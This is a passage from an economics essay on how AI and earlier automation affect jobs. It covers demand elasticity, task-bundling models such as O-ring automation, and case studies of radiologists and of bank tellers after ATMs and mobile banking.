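The early elasticities are especially uncertain. The simpler curve, a quadratic in logarithms, implies an elasticity of about 1.4 for cloth in 1810 instead of 2.13, and about 2.6 for vehicles in 1910 instead of 6.77. For steel, the two curves roughly agree. Both curves give elasticities above 1 at the start and below 1 at the end in all three industries, so the evidence that elasticity fell is much stronger than the evidence for how far it fell.

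Bessen also tested the idea beyond the three industries. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to satiation than demand for services, computers should affect employment more favorably outside manufacturing than within it. Between 1984 and 2007, an average level of computer use was associated with employment growing about 1 percent a year faster in other industries, but with a loss of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing. When Bessen compared each industry only with itself over time, computer use was associated with job losses in both groups, though the losses were larger in manufacturing. Another version used the share of sedentary jobs to isolate the effect of computers and found no significant difference between the two groups. Overall, the results give the theory limited support.

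Trade is a rival explanation for the decline. Bessen's estimates stop in 1995 for cloth and 1982 for steel because after those years Americans increasingly bought clothes and machinery made abroad from foreign cloth and steel, which his consumption figures miss. Extended to 2011, his curves predict 98,000 textile workers and 153,000 steelworkers, but the actual numbers were 16,000 and 100,000. The model explains only 35 percent of the textile jobs lost after 1995.

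Yet most of the decline came earlier. Textile employment fell from 350,000 in 1950 to 120,000 in 1995, close to the model's 134,000. From 1950 to 2011, productivity growth without a matching rise in demand accounted for 71 percent of the job losses in textiles and 80 percent in steel. Trade made the fall much steeper, but it came too late to have caused the turn.

The effect of rising incomes is harder to separate from that of falling prices. Bessen argues that price mattered far more, because output per hour in cotton textiles rose over 800-fold between 1810 and 2011 while real GDP per person rose 30-fold. But in the model, price equals the wage divided by productivity. If wages rose about as much as GDP per person, the real price of cloth fell about 27-fold, so lower prices and higher incomes contributed about equally to making cloth affordable.

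The explanation can still hold despite this. Without better machines, higher wages would have raised the cost of making cloth as much as they raised customers' incomes, and cloth would have become no more affordable. The model therefore treats a pay rise as equivalent to a price cut of the same percentage. Bessen found no significant departure from that assumption, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one.

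Some of the early growth came at the expense of older products. Factory cloth replaced cloth made at home, steel rails had replaced iron ones by the 1880s, and annual production of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. Bessen argues that the older products improved little and disappeared quickly, so they hardly distort the fit. Replacing them may still have made early demand more elastic than it would be for a service with no older alternative.

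New uses could also make demand elastic again after its elasticity has fallen. The model excludes this possibility by keeping the distribution of values fixed, although Bessen acknowledges that new technology can change it. A hypothetical market might have 100 potential purchases with a median value of 1 and a spread of 1, and another 1,000 with a median value of 0.05 and a spread of 0.5. At a price of 1, ε is 0.8. At 0.3, ε falls to 0.2 and demand appears saturated. At 0.1, ε rises to 1.7 because people have begun buying for the low-value uses.

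If labour is the only cost, employment in this market falls by 64 percent as the price drops from 1 to 0.1. It then grows by 65 percent as the price halves to 0.05, but remains 40 percent below its level at a price of 1. A second wave of demand can be ten times the size of the first without restoring the jobs, because by then each unit takes so little labour. Someone looking only at sales when the price was 0.3 could not have known that the second wave was coming.

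### What is known about white-collar services

Direct estimates of demand elasticity are scarce for services such as legal advice and software. Unlike cloth, which statisticians can count in yards, these services have no natural unit, so it is hard to tell a lower price from a smaller or better product. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, cites one suggestive case in which the market for software that searches legal documents for evidence grew rapidly and employment of paralegals rose. That fits elastic demand for document review, but litigation may have grown for other reasons.

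The broadest set of estimates comes from a language model. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the O\*NET descriptions of more than 900 occupations. For each one, the model identified what the occupation produces and estimated how much more of it customers would buy within two to three years if its price fell by 10 percent. The estimated elasticities run from near 0 to about 1.8. Demand for the work of software developers and graphic designers is among the most elastic, while editors are in the middle of the range.

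Richmond describes the estimates as rough indicators and finds them largely consistent with published research. But the model's estimates for teachers are between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72. Errors of that size could easily put an occupation on the wrong side of 1. Richmond also found almost no correlation between an occupation's elasticity and its AI exposure.

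Accounts of OpenAI's research differ on software. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists software developers, lawyers and accountants among the jobs that will "reorganize", meaning that AI can do much of the work and people remain necessary, but demand is not elastic enough to absorb the gain in productivity. But Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reports that the study lists software engineering among the jobs that could grow with AI, which fits Richmond's high elasticity better. Both accounts put legal work and accounting in the "reorganize" category and bookkeeping at high risk of automation.

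Other published figures measure something else or are assumptions. Anthropic's figure of 0.29 describes demand for AI, not for the services people produce with it, and the figure of 1.34 from Caunedo and colleagues describes substitution between occupations. The simulations in *Displacement Is Endogenous* assume values of 1.5 or more, so they don't cover services with inelastic demand.

A rule of thumb may be more useful than any of these numbers. According to OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, lower costs should create new activity where work is digital, discretionary or organised in projects, but little new demand where caseloads, public budgets or legal requirements fix the amount of work.

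By this rule, a company might commission software or translate a website that it would not have paid for at the old price. But the law largely determines how many tax returns and statutory accounts accountants prepare, so they would have to find new demand in advice and analysis. Demand for customer support depends on how many customers have problems. Cheaper support does not increase that number, though it might lead a firm to answer questions it used to ignore. Under this rule, one elasticity per occupation also seems too coarse, since the same translator may work on court documents one day and marketing the next.

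Economists have been asking for better data. In 2019 Bessen called the demand response to AI an empirical question and an important part of the research agenda. Imas names the elasticity of consumer demand and the number of tasks in a job as the two variables that decide whether exposure leads to hiring or layoffs. According to The Argument, an online magazine, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time.

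Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) makes a more specific proposal to add a supplement on AI, with questions about entry-level work and training, to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. This would help researchers notice changes in employment sooner, but a survey of workers cannot measure how customers respond to prices. For that, researchers would need records of what clients paid and how much they bought. They would also need price cuts that were not caused by changes in demand, such as those at firms that happened to get an AI tool earlier than their competitors.

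### Price falls of 90 percent and better products

Even a good estimate of ε from past prices could be far off if AI makes a service much cheaper. Suppose researchers measure an ε of 2 from a small price cut, and the price then falls by 90 percent. If ε stays at 2 and labour is the only cost, the quantity sold grows 100-fold and employment grows tenfold.

In a lognormal market with a spread of 1, an ε of 2 means that buyers are already making about 6 percent of potential purchases, so sales can never grow more than 17-fold. A 90 percent price fall raises sales to 13 times their starting level. As the price falls, employment rises by 85 percent and then drops back to 32 percent above its starting level. Assuming a constant elasticity leads to an even more serious error when ε starts at 1.5, because employment would triple under that assumption but falls by 45 percent in the lognormal market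 after the same price fall.

We can learn little from historical data about price falls this large within a few years. With the productivity growth in cotton textiles, the price of cloth relative to wages took about 80 years to fall by 90 percent. Over those decades people found new uses for cloth, and new generations grew up owning more clothes. If a similar fall took five years, buyers would have far less time to adjust. Bessen limits his analysis of AI to the next ten or twenty years partly because markets might become saturated after that, and a faster fall in prices would saturate them sooner. Richmond likewise warns that costs could drop so far that no plausible rise in demand would preserve the jobs.

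The provider's fee is also only part of what a client spends on a service. Someone who commissions a contract has to spend time explaining what it should cover, reading the drafts and negotiating with the other side. If the fee is 80 percent of the client's total cost, including the value of that time, a 90 percent cut in the fee lowers the total by only 72 percent. As the fee shrinks, the value of the client's time becomes most of the total, and further cuts have less and less effect on demand.

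Better quality can instead raise employment. If a better product makes every use worth 50 percent more to buyers, they buy as much as they would after a one-third price cut. But a price cut from automation also reduces the labour in each unit, whereas better quality need not. In the lognormal market with a spread of 1, when buyers are making half of all potential purchases, such an improvement raises sales by 31 percent. If each unit takes as much labour as before, employment also rises by 31 percent, even though ε is below 1.

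Some improvements reduce sales. Steel rails lasted much longer than iron ones, so a railway needed fewer replacements. Software that gets a client's accounts right the first time could likewise reduce demand for corrections.

Bessen did not adjust for quality, so a car built in 2007 counts the same as one built in 1910. This keeps the employment calculation consistent, because output and productivity use the same unit. But some later buyers were responding to better cars as well as lower prices. Any estimate for AI-assisted services would have the same problem. If an accounting firm's reports become both cheaper and more useful, and researchers attribute all the extra sales to the lower price, they will overestimate ε and predict the crossover too late.

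## How bundling tasks into one job delays or hastens job losses

Employers often give one person a set of tasks, or task bundle, because the tasks depend on one another. The calculations so far leave out this dependence and treat a job as a list of tasks that machines can take over one at a time, with each automated task removing its own share of the work. Bundling affects how much labour a machine saves and when an employer can do without the worker altogether. It can therefore delay job losses for years and then let many of them happen at once.

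### When every task has to be done well

In some jobs, one badly done task spoils the rest. Imas mentions cooks, drummers and programmers, whose work is worth little if they get only most of it right. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) represent such jobs by multiplying the qualities of the tasks. The term "O-ring" comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer borrowed it in 1993 for a theory of production in which one weak step undoes the work on all the others.

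In the model, a worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *b* times the hours spent on it. If the worker divides the time equally, output is (*bh* / *n*)^*n*. Machines then take over *k* of the tasks and do them at a fixed quality, θ. The worker divides the same *h* hours among the remaining tasks, and output becomes

θ^*k* × [*bh* / (*n* − *k*)]^(*n* − *k*)

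Output rises if the machine's quality, θ, exceeds the worker's old quality, *bh* / *n*, multiplied by [(*n* − *k*) / *n*]^((*n* − *k*) / *k*). As long as the worker keeps at least one task, that multiplier is below 1, so automation can raise output even if the machine does its tasks worse than the worker did. The worker makes up the difference by spending more time on the remaining tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

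The table shows a job with five tasks and a ten-hour day. The worker's original quality is 1 on every task, and the machine's is 0.9.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 3.28 |
| 5 | none | none | 0.59 |

Automating one task more than doubles output, and a machine only 41 percent as good as the worker would have been enough to keep output level. But automating a fourth task reduces output, because the worker has become so good at the two remaining tasks that handing one to the machine lowers quality more than extra attention to the other can raise it. Most real jobs would gain less from automation than this, because doubling the time spent on a task rarely doubles its quality.

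The return to automating one task also depends on which others a firm has automated. Suppose renting the machine for one task costs 1.3 times the value of the worker's original output. Automating a single task adds 1.20 times that value, so the firm loses money. Automating two adds 2.75 times that value, which more than covers the rent of 2.6. A firm might therefore automate nothing for years while machines steadily improve, and then automate several tasks at once.

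Employment still depends on the demand elasticity, ε, so none of this guarantees more jobs. If customers want no more than before and value better work the same as more work, the employer in the example needs 78 percent fewer workers after automating three tasks.

Often, though, better work cannot replace more work. A radiology report serves one patient, however good it is. Radiologists who gain time can spend it on better reports, which keeps the number of radiologists needed the same, or on more reports, which reduces that number unless doctors order more scans. The focus mechanism therefore protects jobs only to the extent that someone will pay for the better work.

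Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that the remaining work might not fill the day, in which case employers would need fewer people.

### Why the last task is different

Suppose a firm employs 20 people at $80,000 each in a job with 20 equally long tasks. If the tasks are independent and the firm needs no more output, automating any one of them saves one salary, whether it is the first or the last. But if the 20 people use the time they gain to do their other tasks better, automating the first 19 tasks saves no salaries. When only one task is left, all 20 people spend the whole day on it, and automating it saves all 20 salaries, or $1.6 million a year.

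A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that jobs of this kind should end abruptly, because workers become more and more valuable until a machine can do the last task. If the tasks were independent, an employer could cut a few workers at a time.

However, a worker with only one task left can spend all their time on it, which makes them harder for a machine to match. In the five-task example, replacing the worker on the last task cuts output from 3.28 to 0.59, so an employer might well keep paying the salary. The worker is less protected where quality has a ceiling. A reconciled bank statement cannot be better than correct, so once software reliably gets it right, a clerk's extra attention adds nothing.

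Imas argues that employers will invest most heavily in automating jobs with few tasks, which he calls low-dimensional jobs. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and long-haul drivers mainly do one thing, since other people handle loading and logistics. A management consultant combines at least seven or eight tasks, from analyzing data to winning over a client's staff. The consultant has the higher AI exposure score, but Imas considers the driver more at risk, because reliable self-driving trucks would leave the employer with almost nothing to pay a driver for. The number of tasks is only a rough guide, because it depends on how finely someone divides up the job. It matters more whether the remaining tasks would still justify employing a person.

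### Weak and strong bundles

The O-ring model assumes that one worker does all the remaining human tasks. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) examines when an employer can separate a task from the rest of the job. In its model of a job with two tasks, AI can either help the worker with one of them or do it alone, leaving a person to do the other. The bundle is weak if splitting the tasks costs the employer little, and AI then takes over part of the job. If splitting them costs a lot, the bundle is strong, so the job stays whole and AI makes the worker better at it.

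Garicano describes three sources of this cost in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

- Nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may reveal a much harder problem with the account. A manager at a customer service firm in Hangzhou, which had used its own specialised AI model for two years, said that constant switching between AI and human agents would cost too much.
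- Doing one task makes a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.
- It is hard to tell who caused a mistake. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients, banks and regulators still want someone who is answerable for the result.

Accounting includes some jobs whose tasks are easy to separate and others whose tasks are not. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors and projects 5 percent growth through 2034, but a 6 percent decline for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Garicano's explanation is that recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, while an accountant interprets tax law for a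 particular client and carries legal responsibility for an audit. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of bundling, since demand for advice may also be growing faster than demand for bookkeeping.

A weak bundle does not always lead to job losses. Suppose serving a client takes ten hours of labour, which is the only cost, and AI is free. In a weak bundle, AI does half the work, leaving five hours for the worker. In a strong bundle, AI only assists the worker, who still needs eight hours. If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, employment falls by 29 percent in the weak bundle and by 11 percent in the strong one. If ε is 2, employment doubles in the weak bundle and grows by 25 percent in the strong one.

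This is why Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces workers from weak bundles only when demand is "sufficiently inelastic". For the same reason, a strong bundle limits job gains as well as losses. A person still has to do most of the work, so the service doesn't become cheap enough for customers to buy far more of it.

Splitting a bundle can hurt workers even if it adds jobs. In Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano regards unbundling as the real threat because it can reduce a job to work that many more people can do. But the remaining work can also be the better-paid part, as it was for travel agents. Their employment in the United States is more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak, but those who stayed moved into planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99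 percent in 2025.

Unpredictable work does not protect a job by itself. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy recounts Garicano's example of a receptionist who gets different requests from every visitor but may still lose the job to a kiosk because most of the requests are easy to answer.

### How exposure is spread across a job

Two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can fare differently if workers can shift their effort from automated tasks to others. Hampole and colleagues therefore measure both the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to the AI its employer has adopted and the dispersion of that exposure, which is high when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. A customer service chatbot affects nearly all of an agent's tasks, so even a modest one reduces demand for agents. A system that only files expense reports lets employees spend the time saved on the rest of their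 work.

To test this on data from 2010 to 2023, they used online résumés to find out which employees at each firm were building AI applications and for what purpose. They then measured how closely the description of each application matched the tasks of every occupation. They predicted each firm's adoption from the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually recruits from, because firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive anyway.

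An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14 percent. The same increase in dispersion, with average exposure held constant, raised the share by 8 percent. When AI could do a task, employers also asked for the related skills less often in job advertisements.

These are changes in an occupation's share of jobs within a firm, so they do not show whether the occupation grew or shrank overall. Firms that used AI also expanded, and allowing for this, Hampole and colleagues estimate that the share of total employment in the most exposed jobs rose slightly. Most of the data also predate language models. Earlier AI systems usually did one narrow task, which left workers other tasks to do. If a language model can help with most of a job, average exposure rises while its dispersion across tasks may fall, and by these estimates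 both changes reduce demand for the occupation.

The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps as a chain, passing its results from each step to the next, so that the data scientist checks only the draft. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra checking, but it makes an error more likely.

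Suppose each of the three steps takes an hour by hand, checking a result takes half an hour, and the AI tries again whenever a check fails. Using the AI saves no time until it succeeds at more than half its attempts at a step, but further improvements then reduce the work quickly. At a success rate of 70 percent, the job takes an average of 2.1 hours if a worker checks each step and 1.5 hours if the worker checks only the final result. At 90 percent, the averages fall to 1.7 and 0.7 hours.

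AI cannot carry out a long chain of consecutive steps if the steps that suit it are scattered among steps that do not. Demirer and colleagues contrast a lecturer, who can hand a block of preparation to AI, with a tutor, who prepares examples in the middle of a conversation with the student.

The evidence combines exposure scores, data on how people use Claude, and a GPT model's ordering of each occupation's tasks. Tasks done by AI tended to be next to each other in that order. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, AI did fewer of those tasks where they were more scattered. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring tasks. The results depend on how well the GPT model guessed the order of work, but they suggest another reason why an exposure score is a poor guide to the automated share, *a*.

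### Who can do the remaining work

Automation also changes who is qualified for a job. This can change the number of workers even if demand stays the same, and it can explain why employment and wages move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do every task that has not been automated. If software takes over the easiest tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

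"Expertise", by David Autor and Neil Thompson, attributes the fall in accounting clerks' numbers and rise in their wages, and the rise in inventory clerks' numbers and fall in their wages, to which tasks computers took over. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that called for training. For inventory clerks, computers took over much of the specialised work, such as calculating prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing.

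Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks that had disappeared, and used how rare and specialised the words in each description were to estimate how much expertise the task required. Between 1980 and 2018, occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling wages and rising employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment tending to fall in occupations that lost tasks overall and rise in those that gained them.

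The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because rising productivity saturated demand for their work, as it did for cotton cloth. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that ε is above 1, but they acknowledge that it is plausible. Saturated demand would not by itself explain why the clerks' wages rose, so a change in the required expertise probably played some part. The two explanations have different implications for AI, because training more people could reverse some of the fall if employment fell because few people were qualified, but not if customers wanted no more bookkeeping.

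### Radiologists since 2016

Radiology is the best-known test of whether automating a central task eliminates a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton has since clarified he was talking only about image analysis.

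The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown about 10 percent in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 in May 2023. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and in May 2026 a recruiting platform found 7,469 open positions. Employment is officially projected to grow 2.7 percent between 2024 and 2034, more slowly than in other occupations, according to Wagedex's *Career Outlook*.

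Radiologists have kept their jobs partly because they do much more than read scans. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and reviewing requests for scans. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, labour per scan would fall by 18 percent, and a 22 percent increase in scans would keep employment level. Even if AI took over interpretation completely, a 56 percent increase would be enough.

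Increases of that size have happened before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of the switch at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans. At US hospitals that went digital, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell by half or more. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans grew by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors began ordering scans they would once have considered too slow. Other improvements in imaging also contributed to this growth, so the 60 percent figure overstates the effect of faster reports.

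AI has so far automated much less than 36 percent of the job. According to Mousa, most approved models detect a single condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points in hospitals where they haven't been tested. In a 2024 survey, an estimated 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. Some tools may add work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to track down every finding the software flags and decide which are false.

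With so little of the work automated, a growing headcount is not proof that the occupation would survive the automation of image reading. It is also not proof that AI created the extra jobs, because the aging of the US population and the rise in the number of Americans with health insurance could also explain them.

Narayanan knows of no task at which radiologists beat AI, so the profession's growth suggests to him that treating a job as a bundle of tasks leaves out some of the work. He adds that few people could divide their own job into tasks and believe that automating each one would automate the whole job. Mousa's evidence from hospitals casts doubt on his premise about radiologists, at least for the narrow models she describes. But his point about omitted work is compatible with the bundle explanation, because switching between tasks and deciding what a case needs are part of what keeps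 the tasks in one job.

Law and insurance may matter more than either. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes malpractice policies that cover only readings a licensed physician has reviewed, and Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* reports that patients could not legally use any of ten randomly chosen AI radiology products on their own. Only one had a billing code that let a clinic charge for using it, and only together with a human's work. Few other occupations have this much protection. No law requires a person to look at every post on Facebook or Instagram, and machines make 94 percent of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram.

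The same essay objects to using the number of radiologists as evidence, because their supply is artificially limited and a fall in demand could therefore lower their pay without reducing their number. This is a good reason to check pay, but it has risen along with employment, so demand has evidently not fallen. The radiology case does not show how an occupation with the same mix of tasks would have fared if employers had been free to replace people.

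### When firms redraw the job

Employers decide how to combine tasks into jobs, and they can change those decisions. A job whose tasks seem hard to separate may have stayed whole because no employer has yet had enough reason to split it.

Suppose a week's output takes 40 hours of human work, of which AI could do 24. If splitting the job between people and AI adds 20 hours of explaining cases to the AI and correcting misunderstandings, people still work 36 hours, and the employer may not bother to automate. If better software cuts those 20 hours to 8, people work only 24. The effective automated share has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, although AI can do the same tasks as before and the exposure score has not changed.

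Reorganising can make jobs broader as well as narrower. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standard interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it and use the result. If running the machine requires knowledge of the particular case, the person who has that knowledge tends to take on more tasks. A hospital whose AI reads scans could have one radiologist both consult with doctors and monitor the software, or it could hire a specialist to monitor it.

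Gans also finds that a strong bundle can protect a senior job while eliminating the junior one that used to include the automated task. Occupational statistics might show little change if both jobs have the same title, or a sharp fall if they do not. Garicano expects the loss of junior work to cause trouble later, because beginners have traditionally received training in exchange for doing routine tasks that AI now does almost for free.

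Radiologists' jobs were becoming more specialised before AI could have had much effect. The share who did no interventional work, such as using images to guide instruments into the body, rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). A reader of Mousa's article noted that many radiologists now work remotely and have almost no contact with patients. For them, reading images may take up far more than 36 percent of the day, which would make their jobs easier to automate if the law allows it. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient.

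New firms of this kind do not have to reorganise anyone's job. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models competition between firms made up of people, AI agents or both. In the model, human employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed firms, but can fall suddenly when firms run by AI outcompete those run by people. Teams of people with complementary skills can keep an advantage even after AI becomes more capable than the average person. Large AI firms take over once AI agents also become good enough at coordinating with one another. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and say that current AI agents still coordinate poorly.

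Better AI alone is unlikely to reduce some of the costs of splitting a job. Garicano argues that organisations need someone a court can hold liable and an employer can dismiss, and that the registries, licences and courts that make this possible took centuries to develop. But an employer can meet that need with far fewer people than it has now. For example, one accountant could sign for the work of ten if the law and the insurer accept it.

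A sudden reorganisation could also take an occupation straight past its crossover. In the earlier example, with an ε of 2 and machines that cost a fifth as much as labour, employment peaks when *a* is 0.75. If a strong bundle holds *a* at 0.25 for years and then breaks, and *a* jumps to 0.95, employment goes from 17 percent above its starting level to 13 percent below it without reaching the peak.

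## When a different technology removes the need for the job

An occupation can also lose jobs when a different technology, called an adjacent technology, gives customers another way to get what they need. It can cut employment even if it does most of the worker's tasks badly or not at all, because customers no longer need the worker. In the US, cash machines automated part of bank tellers' work for decades while the number of tellers grew. Mobile banking then let many customers bank without visiting a branch.

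### Bank tellers and the cash machine

The first cash machine in the United States appeared in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019). Customers were slow to start using the machines. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, describes a branch in Queens where Citibank installed machines in 1977 and most customers preferred to queue for a teller. But a transaction cost the bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller, so banks kept installing machines. The number per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000.

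Teller employment rose too. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts it at just under 300,000 in 1970, and econlife (2015), an economics blog, at 500,000 in 1985. The table continues the series with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most come from its survey of employers, published in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the editions for May 2004, May 2007, May 2011 and May 2023. The figures for 2010 and 2025 are the starting points of its employment projections. The last column is FRED's *Employed full time* series, which comes from a household survey and excludes part-time tellers.

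| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 527,000 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | 553,000 | 301,000 |
| 2007 | 608,000 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 544,000 | 283,000 |
| 2023 | 341,000 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,000 | 183,000 |
| 2035 (projected) | 295,000 | – |

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons why ATMs did not reduce the number of tellers. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable. They handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and could sell them profitable services.

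These figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 percent. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, the number of branches would have had to rise by 54 percent to keep employment level, but it rose by only 43 percent. The national total still grew, so either the extra jobs were outside these urban markets or the averages are too rough to multiply.

Banks also had other reasons to open branches. Over several decades, states and the federal government lifted restrictions on where a bank could operate. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes this deregulation as the main driver of the industry's restructuring in that period. Suppose that without cash machines, banks would have opened half as many new urban branches and employed 20 tellers at every urban branch. Urban branches would then have employed over a fifth more tellers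 in 2004 than in 1988, instead of 7 percent fewer.

On that assumption, cash machines were reducing teller employment during the very years now used as a standard example of automation adding jobs. The assumption may overstate the loss, because banks were also opening small branches in supermarkets and shopping malls, which would have needed fewer tellers anyway. Even so, the growth in teller jobs alone doesn't prove that cash machines caused it.

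### How mobile banking bypassed the branch

Oks argues that economists who tell the story of the cash machine leave out the later effect of mobile banking. Cash machines changed how banks served people who came to a branch, and as long as people came, banks had uses for tellers. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and within a few years customers could check balances, move money and deposit cheques from a phone, so they no longer needed to visit a branch. By Oks's count, the number of bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2009, and Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

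A phone app does some of the teller's tasks, such as accepting a cheque, so its difference from a cash machine is less clear-cut than Oks makes it. More important, the tasks that neither technology could do, which had protected tellers from the cash machine, depended on branch visits that mobile banking removed. A teller could sell a loan to a shopkeeper who had come in to deposit the day's takings. Once the shopkeeper stopped coming in, the teller's skill at selling loans was worth much less to the bank, even though no machine could do it.

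Oks's figures make the decline in tellers look steeper than it was because they cover only full-time tellers, whose number fell by 51 percent between 2010 and 2023. The total number of tellers fell by 39 percent over the same period. He also cites the fall in Bank of America's workforce from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but those figures include all the bank's employees, not just tellers.

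Branch closures account for only about half of the teller jobs lost since 2010. The United States had more than 90,000 branches that year and roughly 20,000 fewer by 2023, according to *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, a shorter article by Narayanan and colleagues. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, counted more than 76,000 offices in June 2025. If the number of tellers per branch had stayed at its 2010 level, closures on this scale would have left between 435,000 and 470,000 tellers, but there were only 339,000. (Credit unions employ tellers too, and these branch counts omit them, so the calculation is approximate.)

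The other half of the losses came from smaller teams in the branches that stayed open. Oks's account would explain this if fewer customers came in, but machines may also have done more of the work for each customer who did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects both causes to continue, as fewer people visit the teller window and as video kiosks and more capable cash machines reduce the number of tellers each branch needs.

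Households still use bank branches despite mobile banking. The Chicago Fed's *Bank Branch Access in the Seventh District* (2026) analyses a 2019 survey in which over 80 percent of households had visited a branch in the past year. Among households with an account, 31 percent mainly used mobile banking and 23 percent mainly visited a branch.

### Rival explanations for the decline

Some of the decline came too early for mobile banking to explain it. Oks writes that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, which is roughly true of full-time tellers. But the total number of tellers fell by 8 percent, while the number of branches was still at or near its peak. Banks released their first phone apps only in 2008, so the recession, debit cards and online banking on computers are more likely causes of this early decline.

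The 2008 financial crisis is a weaker explanation for the branch closures that followed. Closures have exceeded openings every year since 2010, but the number of branches began to fall faster around 2015, by which time banks had largely recovered. The crisis may have had a more lasting effect through interest rates. Banks profit from deposits by paying less than the market rate. When market rates stayed close to zero for years, that margin shrank, which made branches less valuable as a way to collect deposits.

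Mergers probably closed some branches, since a merged bank rarely needs two on the same street. The Chicago Fed attributes the decline since 2011 to mergers as well as digital banking. But banks had been merging for decades before 2010 without reducing the total number of branches. Something must have changed to make merged banks close branches they would once have kept, and digital banking is a plausible cause.

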